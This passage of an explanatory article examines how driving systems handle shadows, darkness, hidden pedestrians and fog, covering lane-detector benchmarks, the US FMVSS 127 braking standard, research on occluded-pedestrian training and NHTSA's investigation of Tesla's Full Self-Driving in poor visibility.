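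The language scores also have problems. Zhang and colleagues used the same questions and answers for the original and altered clips. Where they had added pedestrians or cars, a correct description of the new scene may not match the reference answer, which could explain why traffic caused the largest drop (3.51 points). They also write that they fine-tuned these models on LanEvil++, but the benchmark has only test clips for language models. If the models trained on those clips, the drops are probably smaller than they would be on unseen clips.

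### Training on distracting patches

The proposed remedy for lane detectors teaches them to ignore misleading patterns:

1. Select images on which the detector does worse than average.
2. Calculate which areas of each image most influence its output.
3. Cut out areas that have a strong influence but contain little of any real line, and also some that have a weak influence.
4. Paste these patches into other training images.

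The new image is still labeled with the real lane lines, so the detector learns that a line-like patch may not be a lane marking. This training raised accuracy on the misleading patterns by an average of 4.23 points for LaneATT and UFLD. Other training methods, such as mixing whole images, raised it by an average of 1.24 points.

The two detectors had lost 4.9 points on average, so the remedy seems to recover most of the loss, but part of the gain may be a general improvement that would also appear on clean images. For the language models, the remedy combines the image patches with a specially optimised text at the start of each question. It raised the GPT score of DriveLM and Dolphins by 3.82 points, about twice the 1.9 points they had lost to the patterns, so part of that gain is clearly a general improvement. Nobody tested either remedy in a moving car, simulated or real.

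### openpilot and LMDrive in the simulator

For the closed-loop tests, Zhang and colleagues picked eight scenes, two from each group of patterns. openpilot drove a simulated Audi through each scene five times, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), starting 5 to 10 metres before the pattern. The researchers counted the pattern as misleading openpilot if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

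By that rule, road damage misled openpilot in 92.31% of frames. In a scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall. The paper reports that failures with every type of pattern became more frequent as the drive went on, but it gives no percentage for shadows or reflections and no count of collisions.

The 0.285-metre limit is very strict. By the earlier drift formula, a constant error of 0.14 degrees at the tyres would exceed it at 36 km/h. A 1.9-metre-wide car that moved this far from the lane centre would touch the line only if the lane were less than 2.5 metres wide. In Sato and Chen's test, cars moved about 0.2 metres from the centre within one second on normal roads. Some of openpilot's "failures" may therefore be ordinary wandering, but we cannot tell how many without a figure for the unaltered scenes.

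It is also uncertain that openpilot was misreading lane lines. Zhang and colleagues use it to represent conventional lane detection. But according to *openpilot 0.11*, a release announcement from comma.ai, the company began shipping driving models that make no reference to lane lines in 2021. Since version 0.9.6, the model has directly predicted how sharply the car should turn, as *openpilot 0.9.7* explains. The test paper names no version. If it was a recent one, tyre marks may have changed the predicted path without any false lane line in between. (US regulators have since opened an investigation into openpilot, but over crashes into stopped vehicles, as Lambert reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).)

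LMDrive, which drives from sensor data and written instructions, was tested similarly in eight scenes, with five runs of each. It exceeded the sideways limit in 77.5% of cases with the patterns and 11.25% without them. This comparison is much more informative than the openpilot result because it includes the unaltered scenes. However, it is unclear what the percentages count, since 11.25% of 40 runs is 4.5 runs. In the scene where a railing casts bright strips on the road, LMDrive hit the roadside, which is the study's clearest case of a shadow leading to a crash, though only in simulation.

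The 2024 study also tested Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, which stopped in six of eight scenes. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of weakness, but stopping may well be the safer response to markings that make no sense, at least on an empty road.

### Small robots and real roads

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2026 paper's "real-world" driving tests on a table-top model of a road. They rebuilt four routes from the simulator, made shadows with an adjustable lamp and imitated road damage with textured patches. A run succeeded if the robot finished the route without a collision.

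| Robot and model | Finished without patterns | Finished with patterns |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot, with LaneATT | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO Pro, with Dolphins and another language model | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Both drops are far too large to be chance. Photographs show each robot colliding on a route with shadows, but the totals don't separate shadows from road damage. For JetBot, the researchers found that shadows hid parts of the lane boundaries, so LaneATT misplaced the centre of the lane and the robot turned the wrong way.

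JetBot's steering is much cruder than a car's. Every half second it turns left, turns right or goes straight, depending on where the lane centre appears in the image. A small error in the detected centre can make it turn left instead of going straight, where a car would only adjust its wheels slightly. The steering rule as printed would turn the robot away from the centre, but this must be a slip, since the robot finished 80% of the normal runs.

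The LIMO result shows that the language scores are a poor measure of driving performance. Shadows had lowered Dolphins' GPT score by 0.34 points and road damage had lowered it by 1.29, but the robot using Dolphins went from finishing more than half of its runs to finishing one in ten.

There is less evidence from real roads. For the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues filmed roads repeatedly at different times and in different weather, then selected 1,400 images containing the 14 patterns. LaneATT's accuracy was 13.55 points lower with shadows than in matching normal scenes, and 12.84 points lower with reflections. Both drops are larger than in the simulator, but the researchers picked the images by hand, which probably favoured striking examples, and they used a version of LaneATT trained on real motorways.

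LanEvil++ also reports a test in which a real car in driver-assistance mode drove through a shadow and steered noticeably off course. The car was not yet on sale and is covered by a confidentiality agreement, so the paper gives no distance, speed or number of attempts.

### How long a false line lasts

As with steering errors, the danger depends on how long an error lasts. In a 300-frame drive, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points if the detector misses 5% of the lane points in every frame. The missed points may well be the most distant ones, which hardly affect the steering. Accuracy falls by the same amount if the detector misses every line in 15 consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second and 72 km/h, the car then travels 15 metres without detecting a lane line.

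Tracking lanes over time protects against brief errors. If a program moves its estimate of a line one tenth of the way towards each new detection, a false line one metre away shifts the estimate by 10 centimetres after one frame and by 65 centimetres after ten frames, or half a second. Tracking therefore helps with a lamp post's shadow that lies across the road, which the car soon passes, but much less with the shadow of a railing that runs beside the lane for 100 metres, which stays in view for five seconds at 72 km/h.

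*LSM* (2024) proposes a safety score for lane detection that takes this into account. A sideways error lowers the score only if it persists over a minimum distance, and the tolerance depends on the widths of the lane and the car. LanEvil++ could support such a score because its images are consecutive, but its published averages count each frame separately. The closed-loop tests also started openpilot and LMDrive just before the pattern, which gave them little time to track the real lines first. This probably made the results worse than they would be mid-drive.

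### Lane keeping in production cars

Data from production cars confirm that similar errors affect steering, although neither study isolates the effect of shadows. *OpenLKA* (2025), a collection of driving recordings, reports that strong sunlight reflecting off the road caused false lane detections and erratic steering. In heavy rain, one car drifted more than a metre to the right before its lane keeping switched off. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that when spray or snow covered the markings, some cars followed the wrong line and deviated widely, while others followed the correct one.

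In a car with lane keeping assistance, the driver is supposed to catch such errors, and the dashboard shows whether the system detects the lane. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, checked that display in about 11 hours of driving with 13 car models. They had no record of what each car's software detected, so they compared the display with a second vision system's confidence and with the driver's steering. They used how often the three agreed to estimate that the display showed a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect.

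The display sometimes showed a detected lane while the second system had low confidence. When this happened and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the display and the second system agreed. Difficult stretches of road may cause both the poor detection and the extra movement, so the missing warning may not be what causes the movement. But without a warning, the driver has no signal to take over when the car is holding its lane less steadily.

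## Braking for pedestrians in the dark and behind parked cars

A car that keeps to its lane must still brake to avoid hitting a person standing in that lane. US law defines this kind of crash avoidance as a pass-or-fail track test. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg, including those with a human driver.

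### What a car has to do to pass

Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the up-to-date online text, only the result counts. The car must warn the driver and then brake so that it does not touch the mannequin in its way. The tester may choose any speed within these ranges:

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Daylight | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Yes | Yes |
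| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Yes | No |
| Child walking out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Yes | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Yes | Yes |

The tester runs the dark tests separately with low beams and with high beams. Similar tests, run only in daylight, cover braking behind another vehicle. In these tests, the car must avoid contact at up to 80 km/h when it brakes by itself and at up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes.

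The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux, as on a dull day, and dark as at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Dusk and most lit streets fall between the two, so the tests do not cover them. The tests also exclude rain, fog, wet roads, dirty sensors, and driving towards or away from a low sun. The system must warn the driver if dirt on a sensor reduces its performance, but the standard includes no test of that warning.

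Two more tests check for needless braking. The car travels at 80 km/h in daylight, over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test and between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to the driver's own braking. Neither test involves shadows, glare or darkness, so a system that brakes for a shadow could pass both.

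### Why a single touch is a failure

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeds in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It estimated that a pedestrian struck at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious one or worse. Allowing low-speed contact would result in about 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death each year.

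The rule on repeat runs matters at least as much. A car that hits the mannequin one time in four would pass a test requiring at least five runs out of seven without contact about 76% of the time, but would avoid contact in all seven only 13% of the time.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that a system sensitive enough to avoid all contact will also brake when nothing is there, and that the driver behind may then run into the car. NHTSA called this speculative, since no carmaker had supplied data showing that needless braking would increase. In its cost analysis, NHTSA assumed, also without data, that the amount of needless braking would stay the same, and acknowledged that nobody had enough data to measure how often it happens now.

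NHTSA estimated the benefits of the standard at 17 to 21 times its costs, so the benefits would still exceed the costs if the standard caused some extra rear-end crashes. The agency plans to address needless braking, a frequent complaint from Tesla drivers, through defect investigations and recalls. That may work for faults that recur often enough for drivers to report them, but only after the cars are on the road.

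Europe's approval test is more lenient than the American one. UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies to new cars, tests braking for pedestrians in daylight, at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. At the higher speeds, the car may still hit the mannequin if it has slowed enough first, and the tester may repeat a failed run. The regulation has no test with a child behind parked cars. A car could therefore pass the European test and fail the American one in the dark.

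### Three cars at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, began rating automatic braking for pedestrians at night in 2022. According to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned only a basic score or no credit.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) examined how clothing and street lighting affect automatic braking. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux or at 20 lux. These runs all used low beams. A few extra runs used high beams with black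 clothing and no street lighting.

| Car (2023 model) | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% (about 46) | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% (about 52) | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% (one) | 98% |

The Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda but usually at a lower speed. The Subaru's only collision involved the reflective strips, so a 2023 car could nearly always avoid a pedestrian at night at this speed. However, FMVSS 127 includes tests with a crossing pedestrian at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h.

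The runs closest to FMVSS 127's dark test are those with black clothing, low beams and no street lighting. In those runs, the Honda did not slow down at all and the Mazda lost 30% of its speed on average. With high beams, the average reductions were 40% for the Honda and 68% for the Mazda. The standard tests low and high beams separately, so a carmaker cannot pass by relying on high beams, which drivers often leave off.

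Clothing that helps drivers see pedestrians sometimes made the braking worse. The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket, and neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips at any level of street lighting. The Mazda slowed by 84% for plain black clothing under 20 lux of street lighting.

This resembles a metamorphic test with real cars. The mannequin, road and crossing speed stay the same, so changing the clothes should not affect whether the car stops. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may detect the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They also warn that standard test mannequins may lead carmakers to design systems too narrowly. FMVSS 127 has this weakness because it specifies the mannequins and does not vary their clothing.

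Kidd and Spivey left open whether it would help to put reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, as road workers wear, instead of black. The motoring organisation AAA tested such clothing later that year with four cars, a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the clothing did not worsen the cars' performance by day. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

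With the mannequin in standard clothing, the four cars avoided it in 60% of night runs at 40 km/h. This is a large improvement on AAA's similar 2019 test, in which no car avoided it. But the cars still failed in the other 40% of runs, which is far from meeting a no-contact rule. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

### The deadline moves

FMVSS 127 currently applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In 2024, NHTSA argued that this was achievable because systems were improving quickly. In IIHS tests of braking for a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided contact in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year.

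The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the new administration reviews the rule. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also add a way to check that systems detect their own malfunctions. It is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands.

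The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group says the proposal is especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The delay therefore affects how well the brakes must work. The night tests support NHTSA's view that many cars are not ready, but the Forester's results weaken the argument that the technology is out of reach.

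### Stopping within the distance that is clear

Better night vision does not help with a child behind a parked van, so the safety property has to limit the car's speed before anyone appears. The car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road that is certain to stay clear. Its stopping distance is

d = v · r + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, r the reaction time and b the braking in m/s². The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose r is 0.5 seconds, b is 8 m/s² and a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, the car stops in about 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it needs about 19 metres. It travels almost 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 38 km/h.

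Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop in a given distance:

v = −b · r + √(b² · r² + 2 · b · d)

For 12 metres, that speed is 37.5 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h is only a third faster, but it reaches the child at more than three quarters of its original speed.

The child test in FMVSS 127 is easier than this example. The child mannequin walks at 5 km/h, and the parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres to the right of the centre of the test car's path. At 50 km/h, the test car covers 22 metres while the mannequin walks the 2.2 metres from the parked cars to the centre of the path. The car is therefore about 22 metres away when the mannequin emerges, 3 metres more than it needs to stop.

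By this estimate, the system has about 0.7 seconds to react. The Alliance's simulation gave only 0.35 seconds for one version of the test, possibly because it allowed for the time that brakes take to reach full force. Both figures assume a walking child. A child running at a little over 9 km/h would emerge 12 metres ahead of the car, and even if the system reacted in half a second, the car would hit the child at 38 km/h.

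The tester also holds the car's speed steady until the system warns or brakes. The test therefore measures how fast the system reacts and gives no credit for slowing down beforehand, as a careful driver does beside a row of parked cars.

### How slow is slow enough?

It is hard to say which stretch of road is certain to stay clear when a child could step out from between any two parked cars, including the pair just ahead of the bumper. The car can then rely only on the time the child needs to cross the gap between the parked cars and its own path. If the gap is g metres wide and the child moves at speed u, the car is sure to stop before the child is in front of it only if

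v ≤ b · (g/u − r)

With the parked cars placed as in FMVSS 127, a car 1.9 metres wide passes them with a gap of 1.25 metres. A child walking at 5 km/h crosses that gap in 0.9 seconds, and the car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 11.5 km/h or less. At that speed, driving down a 200-metre street would take just over a minute instead of 14 seconds. A child running at 10 km/h crosses the gap in 0.45 seconds, which is less than the car's reaction time, so the car could not stop in time at any speed.

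Steering 0.75 metres further from the parked cars raises the car's safe speed limit for a walking child from 11.5 to 27 km/h. The safest steering angle therefore depends on people the camera cannot see, and a network that holds the same line past a row of vans as past an empty kerb loses this protection.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to find a workable limit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS calculates safe distances with a cautious version of the stopping formula. For a stationary obstacle, it is

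d = v · r + ½ · a · r² + (v + a · r)² / (2b)

Here a is the strongest acceleration the car might apply before it reacts, and b is now the braking it can reliably achieve. With a at 2 m/s² and the other values unchanged, the safe distance at 30 km/h increases from 8.5 to 9.9 metres.

For hidden road users, RSS adds exposure time, the first moment at which the car could see the person. Until then, the car must allow for someone emerging at any speed up to a stated reasonable limit. If the person was moving faster than that, under RSS the car is not responsible for the collision. The car can drive at a normal speed if the limit assumed for the person is low, but must drive very slowly if it is high.

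Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this approach because a car that guarded against everything a person could do would be useless in traffic. The calculation above supports this choice, since a strict rule would bring cars almost to a halt on many residential streets. But a car that follows RSS perfectly can still hit a child who runs faster than the assumed limit. RSS therefore guarantees that the car is not to blame, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it avoids crashes. Someone also has to choose the limit, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether 5 or 10 km/h is reasonable outside a school.

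### Training a car to slow down early

Human drivers slow down beside parked cars without calculating anything, and a driving network might learn to do the same. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this to three existing driving systems. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which include a language model, while LAW has no language model.

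The researchers rebuilt real street scenes from nuScenes with Gaussian splatting and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. The pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before a car at the planned speed would reach the crossing point. In the FMVSS 127 child test at 50 km/h, the equivalent time is about 1.6 seconds.

The researchers paired each pedestrian scene with one that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A program with fixed rules demonstrated the correct driving in both, slowing down before the parked vehicle, then braking if a pedestrian emerged and driving on if not. After each round of training, the researchers generated more examples with the timings at which the system still failed most often.

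They first tested the planned paths at fixed points in 200 new pairs of scenes, without letting the system drive. The table shows the results before and after five rounds.

| System | Collision-free | Slows before the parked vehicle | Brakes after the pedestrian appears | Brakes needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% → 57.9% | 10.0% → 57.5% | 9.0% → 11.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% → 76.5% | 29.7% → 63.1% | 4.5% → 18.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
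| LAW | 96.7% → 79.1% | 100% → 87.2% | 3.5% → 55.0% | 100% → 0.6% |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down early, and still seldom braked harder once the pedestrian was in view. Before training, LAW had the best collision-free rate of the three because it hardly moved, and that rate fell once training got it moving.

Leaving the twin scenes out of ReCogDrive's training had a similar effect. The collision-free rate was 94.4% without them, compared with 75.1% for the version trained with them for the same time. But when no pedestrian was present, the progress score fell from 0.669 to 0.224 without the twin scenes. The rate of needless braking rose only from 0.3% to 5%, so most of the problem would have been missed if only needless braking had been measured. A safety test for hidden road users needs to measure how far the car gets as well as whether it brakes.

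Luo and colleagues then let the systems drive in the simulator and gave them two more rounds of training there. Safe passage means the car got past the crossing point without a collision or any other event that ended the drive.

| System | Stage | Hit the pedestrian | Safe passage | Progress without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 0.948 |
| AutoVLA | After the first five rounds | 74.9% | 22.7% | 0.978 |
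| AutoVLA | After two more, while driving | 12.3% | 78.5% | 0.915 |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 0.747 |
| ReCogDrive | After the first five rounds | 9.8% | 42.9% | 0.788 |
| ReCogDrive | After two more, while driving | 4.9% | 85.9% | 0.954 |
| LAW | Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.041 |
| LAW | After the first five rounds | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.985 |
| LAW | After two more, while driving | 1.8% | 42.3% | 0.962 |

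The first five rounds more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate in recorded-image tests, where it only planned paths, but also more than doubled its collisions in closed-loop tests, where it drove. The two kinds of test again gave different results, and a team that looked only at the planned paths would have released the more dangerous version. The paper emphasises that the last two rounds raised AutoVLA's rate of safe passage by 55.8 percentage points, but the gain over the original system is 19 points.

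Finally, the researchers had ReCogDrive control the speed of a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy, without further training on real driving. Each version made five runs, and a run counted as safe if the safety driver did not have to brake. The original version had one safe run, the version from the first five rounds had four, and the version with the most training had two. With so few runs, a difference as large as one against four would arise by chance about one time in five.

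The two trained versions also ranked in the opposite order in the simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest that training while driving made the system concentrate on the first point of its planned path at the expense of the rest. The version with four safe runs was moving at a median of 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, against 14 km/h for the original and 16 km/h for the most trained version.

None of these speeds was too high for the car to stop in time. At 14 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 3 metres, and the original version typically had more than 7 metres left when the dummy came into view. The safety driver still had to intervene in four runs out of five because this version barely braked, slowing by a median of 3.5 km/h after the dummy appeared. Even the best version never stopped completely.

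## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust: the US defect investigation

NHTSA sets tests for new cars and also investigates suspected defects in cars already on the road. Since October 2024 it has been investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it.

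### From four crashes to nine

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The Tom's Guide article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* identifies the car as a Model Y and the location as Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is inadequate.

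NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after finding four reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions but does not match them to individual crashes, so it does not show that the Arizona crash happened in glare.

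On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, in two documents that are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. The scope had grown, and the wording of the suspected defect had changed:

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
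|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not react appropriately to poor visibility | FSD does not detect that its view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

NHTSA next sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), on 2 July 2026. Tesla had to answer by 12 August or could be fined up to $27,874 a day. The case was still open in early December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article dated 5 December, mentions neither a reply from Tesla nor a decision by NHTSA. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it, so it is weak evidence for anything more than that the case was still being discussed.

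### A warning that comes in time

The property NHTSA now applies requires FSD to detect when its cameras have a poor view and warn the driver early enough to act. A car that steered steadily through fog and hit nothing would still violate this property if it gave no warning.

The 2024 wording covered how the car itself responds, but the newer wording does not. Under the newer wording alone, a car that warned the driver in good time but drove on into the fog at full speed would pass, while one that slowed down by itself without a warning would fail, although slowing down may protect people better.

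According to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself, which leaves the driver responsible. The focus on warnings fits this position, because a driver can only take over in time if something shows that it is necessary. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to someone who said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

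NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary darkness and rain mostly fall outside that definition because headlights and wipers deal with them. The investigation therefore covers different conditions from the required braking tests, which include darkness but exclude fog and low sun.

How early a warning has to come depends on speed. If the driver needs r seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, and the car then brakes at b, a warning about an obstacle must come at least

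r + v / (2b)

seconds before the car would reach it at its current speed v. This is the earlier stopping distance divided by v. Suppose r is 2.5 seconds, b is 7 m/s² and the car is travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph). The warning must come about 4.6 seconds ahead, when the obstacle is still 133 metres away. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the obstacle comes into view only 2.1 seconds ahead. By then it is too late for a warning, so the fog itself has to trigger one.

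In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor conditions or gave an alert only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between fog or glare coming into view and FSD recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and FSD switching itself off.

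### How software can detect a poor view

Some signs of a poor image are easy to calculate. Many pixels at their maximum value suggest glare, and low contrast across the whole image suggests fog. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past. Where two cameras cover the same area, software can compare their images. A neural network can also learn from labelled examples of fog, glare and dust to score each image, and the car then warns the driver when the score passes a threshold.

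Tesla appears to use the last method. NHTSA asks about two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and false detections. These questions make sense only for a trained classifier. The second name may refer to the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but NHTSA does not say so in the letter.

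A detector of this kind can fail because an image is rarely poor everywhere at once. In even fog, the contrast of an object falls with its distance d:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast close up, and β is larger in denser fog. Suppose 5% of the contrast remains at 100 metres. Then 74% remains at 10 metres, so nearby lane markings are still clear enough for the car to hold its lane. But only 9% remains at 80 metres, and a driver at motorway speed needs more than 80 metres to stop. Good lane keeping in fog is therefore no evidence that the system can detect a stopped car far ahead.

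Glare can affect an even smaller area. A car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away spans about one degree of the camera's view, so a small bright patch can hide it completely. A detector that scores the image as a whole may well rate that frame as good. The driving software then has no data showing that the car is there, as with a pedestrian behind a parked van.

The threshold is a compromise between missed warnings and false ones. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and the detector recognises 95% of those seconds but also raises an alarm in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 seconds, it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong two times out of three. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more poor images.

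NHTSA evidently suspects that Tesla made this kind of trade. It asks Tesla to identify every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and to report any resulting loss in correct detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even when a detector works perfectly, a driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss a silent yellow message. The lane-keeping displays that Yang and colleagues checked often failed to warn drivers in a similar way.

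### What Tesla changed

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if it had been installed at the time. The other six would presumably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the detector both as first released and as updated.

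On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a change to how FSD reads its cameras, a breakthrough called direct photon counting that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could help with some glare. For example, if the sensor measures light from 0 to 4,095 and ordinary processing turns everything above 3,000 plain white, a car at 3,200 against a sky at 3,600 disappears from the processed picture but remains distinguishable in the raw data. If the sun pushes both to 4,095, they are indistinguishable in the raw data too. The method can help only to a limited extent with fog and dust, because they weaken the contrast before the light reaches the camera.

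"Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim, and the documents NHTSA has released include no measurements from Tesla. The agency has asked for the tests, a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

试驾备忘录's article also reports that FSD V15, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. Slowing the car enough would address the danger more directly than an alert does. At 16 metres per second (58 km/h), the driver in the fog example could stop within the 60 metres of visible road. But the software can only slow down for fog it has detected, so the new behaviour probably depends on the same kind of detector that NHTSA doubts.

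### "Radar Saves Us" and the case for a second sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The agency has now asked for the emails, test records and technical reports underlying the document.

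NHTSA has not released the document, and its title doesn't show whether it describes crashes that radar prevented, a proposal that others rejected, or something else. The title could suggest that Tesla knew it was giving up something important, and 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report from the news site Electrek, comes close to concluding this. According to the article, engineers had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them.

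Musk argues for using cameras alone because several sensors can contradict each other, and he says the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one. The argument has some force, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that in fog a camera and a radar each miss 10% of the vehicles ahead, that each falsely reports a vehicle 1% of the time when the road is empty, and that their errors are independent.

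| Rule for braking | Vehicles missed | False detections on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports a vehicle | 1% | 2% |
| Both sensors report a vehicle | 19% | 0.01% |

Under either rule, adding the radar makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. Real systems weight each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions. This works better than either simple rule, but the system must recognize when a sensor has become unreliable, which Tesla's detector has to do even without radar.

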